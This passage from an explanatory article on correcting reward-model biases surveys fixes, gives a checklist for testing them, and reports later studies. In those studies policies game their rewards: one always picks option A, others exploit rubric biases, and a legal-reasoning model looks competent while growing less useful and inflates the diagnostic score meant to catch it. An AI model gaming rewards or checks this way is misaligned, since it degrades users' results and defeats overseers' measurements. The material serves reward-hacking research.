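The within-prompt correlation doesn't show whether a fix improved quality. Removing the length direction brought the AllenAI model's correlation close to zero but produced the lowest win rate in the table. Calibration gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest length preference in the table, yet its win rate rose slightly. Most of these changes are small, and length-controlled win rates can still shift with length.

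Tests on fixed pairs can also underestimate how much a correction helps. Removing the length direction from DeBERTa left its accuracy close to chance in the earlier test on pairs of mathematics answers. Under best-of-64, the same correction raised the share of correct solutions from 32.8% to 36.4%.

Removing the length direction did better overall than calibration, with a higher win rate for four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth worked on both the method and the re-test, so an independent replication would be useful. The re-test also used one calibration setting without tuning it and didn't measure drift in untargeted features, so it can't show whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

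### What 30 published fixes reported

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing reward biases and found none with enough evidence to certify success. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-N re-test. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track enough untargeted features. The remaining 13 either didn't isolate the fix's effect on the policy's quality or didn't measure it.

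Length-regularised DPO is one of the five. Park and colleagues found no significant change in its win rates, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that one drop on summarisation, from about 56% to 45%, was significant. Each setting had only one training run.

The survey also covers several methods that combine sensitivity and invariance or handle many shortcuts together.

| Method | Evidence from optimised policies | Main gaps |
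|---|---|---|
| Crome | Better results in best-of-N and online DPO, with length and refusals of harmless requests tracked | Confidence and sycophancy, a second starting policy, uncertainty |
| RRM | Higher length-controlled win rate with shorter answers | Any feature other than length, a second starting policy |
| Kim, Oh and Lee's paired data | Length-controlled win rate up from 19.0% to 37.2% with shorter answers | Any feature other than length, a second starting policy |
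| ODIN | Better scores than a standard reward model's policies at equal length | Any feature other than length, a second starting policy |
| PRISM | None that isolates the effect of the fix | True quality, drift in any feature |

Crome comes closer than most papers to checking for a replacement shortcut. Best-of-N selection with Crome refused harmless requests only 0.1 to 0.7 points more often than with the plain reward model, so refusal does not seem to have become a major new shortcut. Nobody has checked whether Crome's policies became more confident, and none of the 30 papers measured how confident an optimised policy's answers were.

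PRISM's near-zero correlations were measured on fixed answers, so they don't show what a policy would do. One reward-model test of Kim, Oh and Lee's method used only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that had started to favour brevity would pass it easily.

The survey's verdict means that these methods have not been shown to meet a demanding standard, not that they have failed. Most of the papers appeared before anyone had proposed that standard.

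### A checklist for testing a fix

The recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution* are written for two audiences, people who develop fixes and people who build benchmarks. For someone who wants to test a single fix, they can be put in this order:

1. Choose a measure of true quality that doesn't share the reward model's weaknesses, such as verified correctness or human judgement. List the features to watch, including at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and decide how large a change would matter.
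2. On fixed answers, compare reward and length within each prompt, before and after the fix. Compare the standard deviation of the scores as well.
3. Optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, with the same starting model and settings. Best-of-N is the cheapest way to do this.
4. Measure true quality and every listed feature on both policies' answers, with uncertainty.
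5. Classify the outcome from the change in quality and the drifts.
6. If quality did not improve, try the fix at partial strength. An improvement means that the fix was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.
7. Repeat the test with a starting model from a different family. If the fix was fitted to data, also refit it on data from a different source.

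In the GRPO experiment at $\lambda = 8$, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 0.15 and stated confidence rose by 0.04, both statistically significant changes. Under the checklist, this is harmful substitution if confidence counts as spurious. If confidence counts as relevant to quality, no untargeted spurious feature drifted, and the results indicate overcorrection.

At $\lambda = 4$, accuracy fell by 0.04 and confidence rose by 0.02. These changes are close to the threshold and come from only four seeds, so the result is compatible with no effect or with mild substitution. The half-strength penalty also didn't improve accuracy, so nothing suggests that a weaker penalty would have raised quality by this measure. Steps 2 and 7 are missing because the experiment used one reward model and one starting policy and didn't report the spread of the scores.

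### How long to train and which features to watch

Several later experiments are relevant to the checklist, although none re-tests the theorems or the GRPO result. A short training run can end before the damage appears. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions with a rubric-based reward improved on an independent quality score until about step 240, when the score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the score had fallen below that peak, even though the training reward had kept rising.

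*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers added one known bias at a time to the reward, such as a preference for certain words or for self-praise. They tested eight combinations of bias and dataset. In six, the policy eventually exploited the bias, after delays that varied widely. In the other two it did not, perhaps because the behaviour was too rare in the policy's answers for training to reinforce it. A policy may therefore never exploit a bias found in its reward model, but if it hasn't done so after a few hundred steps, it still might later.

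Susceptibility to shortcuts also varies between policies. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which option A was always correct, so a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. On a test with the correct option placed at random, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, compared with 67% after training without this flaw. Some larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems. Size alone did not predict which models would take the shortcut, which supports testing more than one starting policy.

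The quality measure also needs protection from shortcuts. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a legal-reasoning model learned to look competent while becoming less useful. The researchers had built a diagnostic score to detect this, but the score relied on surface signals, and training inflated it as well.

Automated searches can suggest features for the list in step 1. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six patterns that might allow reward hacking and used them to create training data that made three reward models more robust on fixed benchmarks. Lamparth and colleagues point out that, after such a search, someone still has to measure the patterns again in the optimised policy's answers.

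### Fixes that also teach sensitivity

The first theorem concerns fixes that remove one feature from an existing reward. Crome and similar methods retrain the reward model on new data, which can change every weight. Lamparth and colleagues expect their conclusion to extend to such methods but don't prove it. The second theorem does apply to these methods, because it depends only on the two policies' answers.

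The earlier example with four starting policies suggests how added sensitivity might change the result. Suppose training removes the weight on length and also raises the weight on quality from 1 to $1 + s$. With $\beta = 1$ and no correlation between confidence and quality, the changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = s - \rho_{\ell q}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\rho_{\ell c}$$

where $\rho_{\ell q}$ and $\rho_{\ell c}$ are the correlations of length with quality and with confidence. If $s = 1$, quality rises for all four policies, by between 0.5 and 1.5, so overcorrection and harmful substitution no longer occur. Confidence still rises by 0.5 for policies B and C. In this example, enough added sensitivity prevents the loss of quality but leaves the side effects in place.

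This depends on the training data teaching the right attribute. If a language model makes answers "more accurate" partly by removing their hedges, the sensitivity pairs will also raise the weight on confidence, and the drift will be larger. Tie pairs that differ in stated confidence could counter this if the two answers are equally good. A trainer would need to build these pairs carefully, because a confident wrong answer is usually worse than a hedged one.
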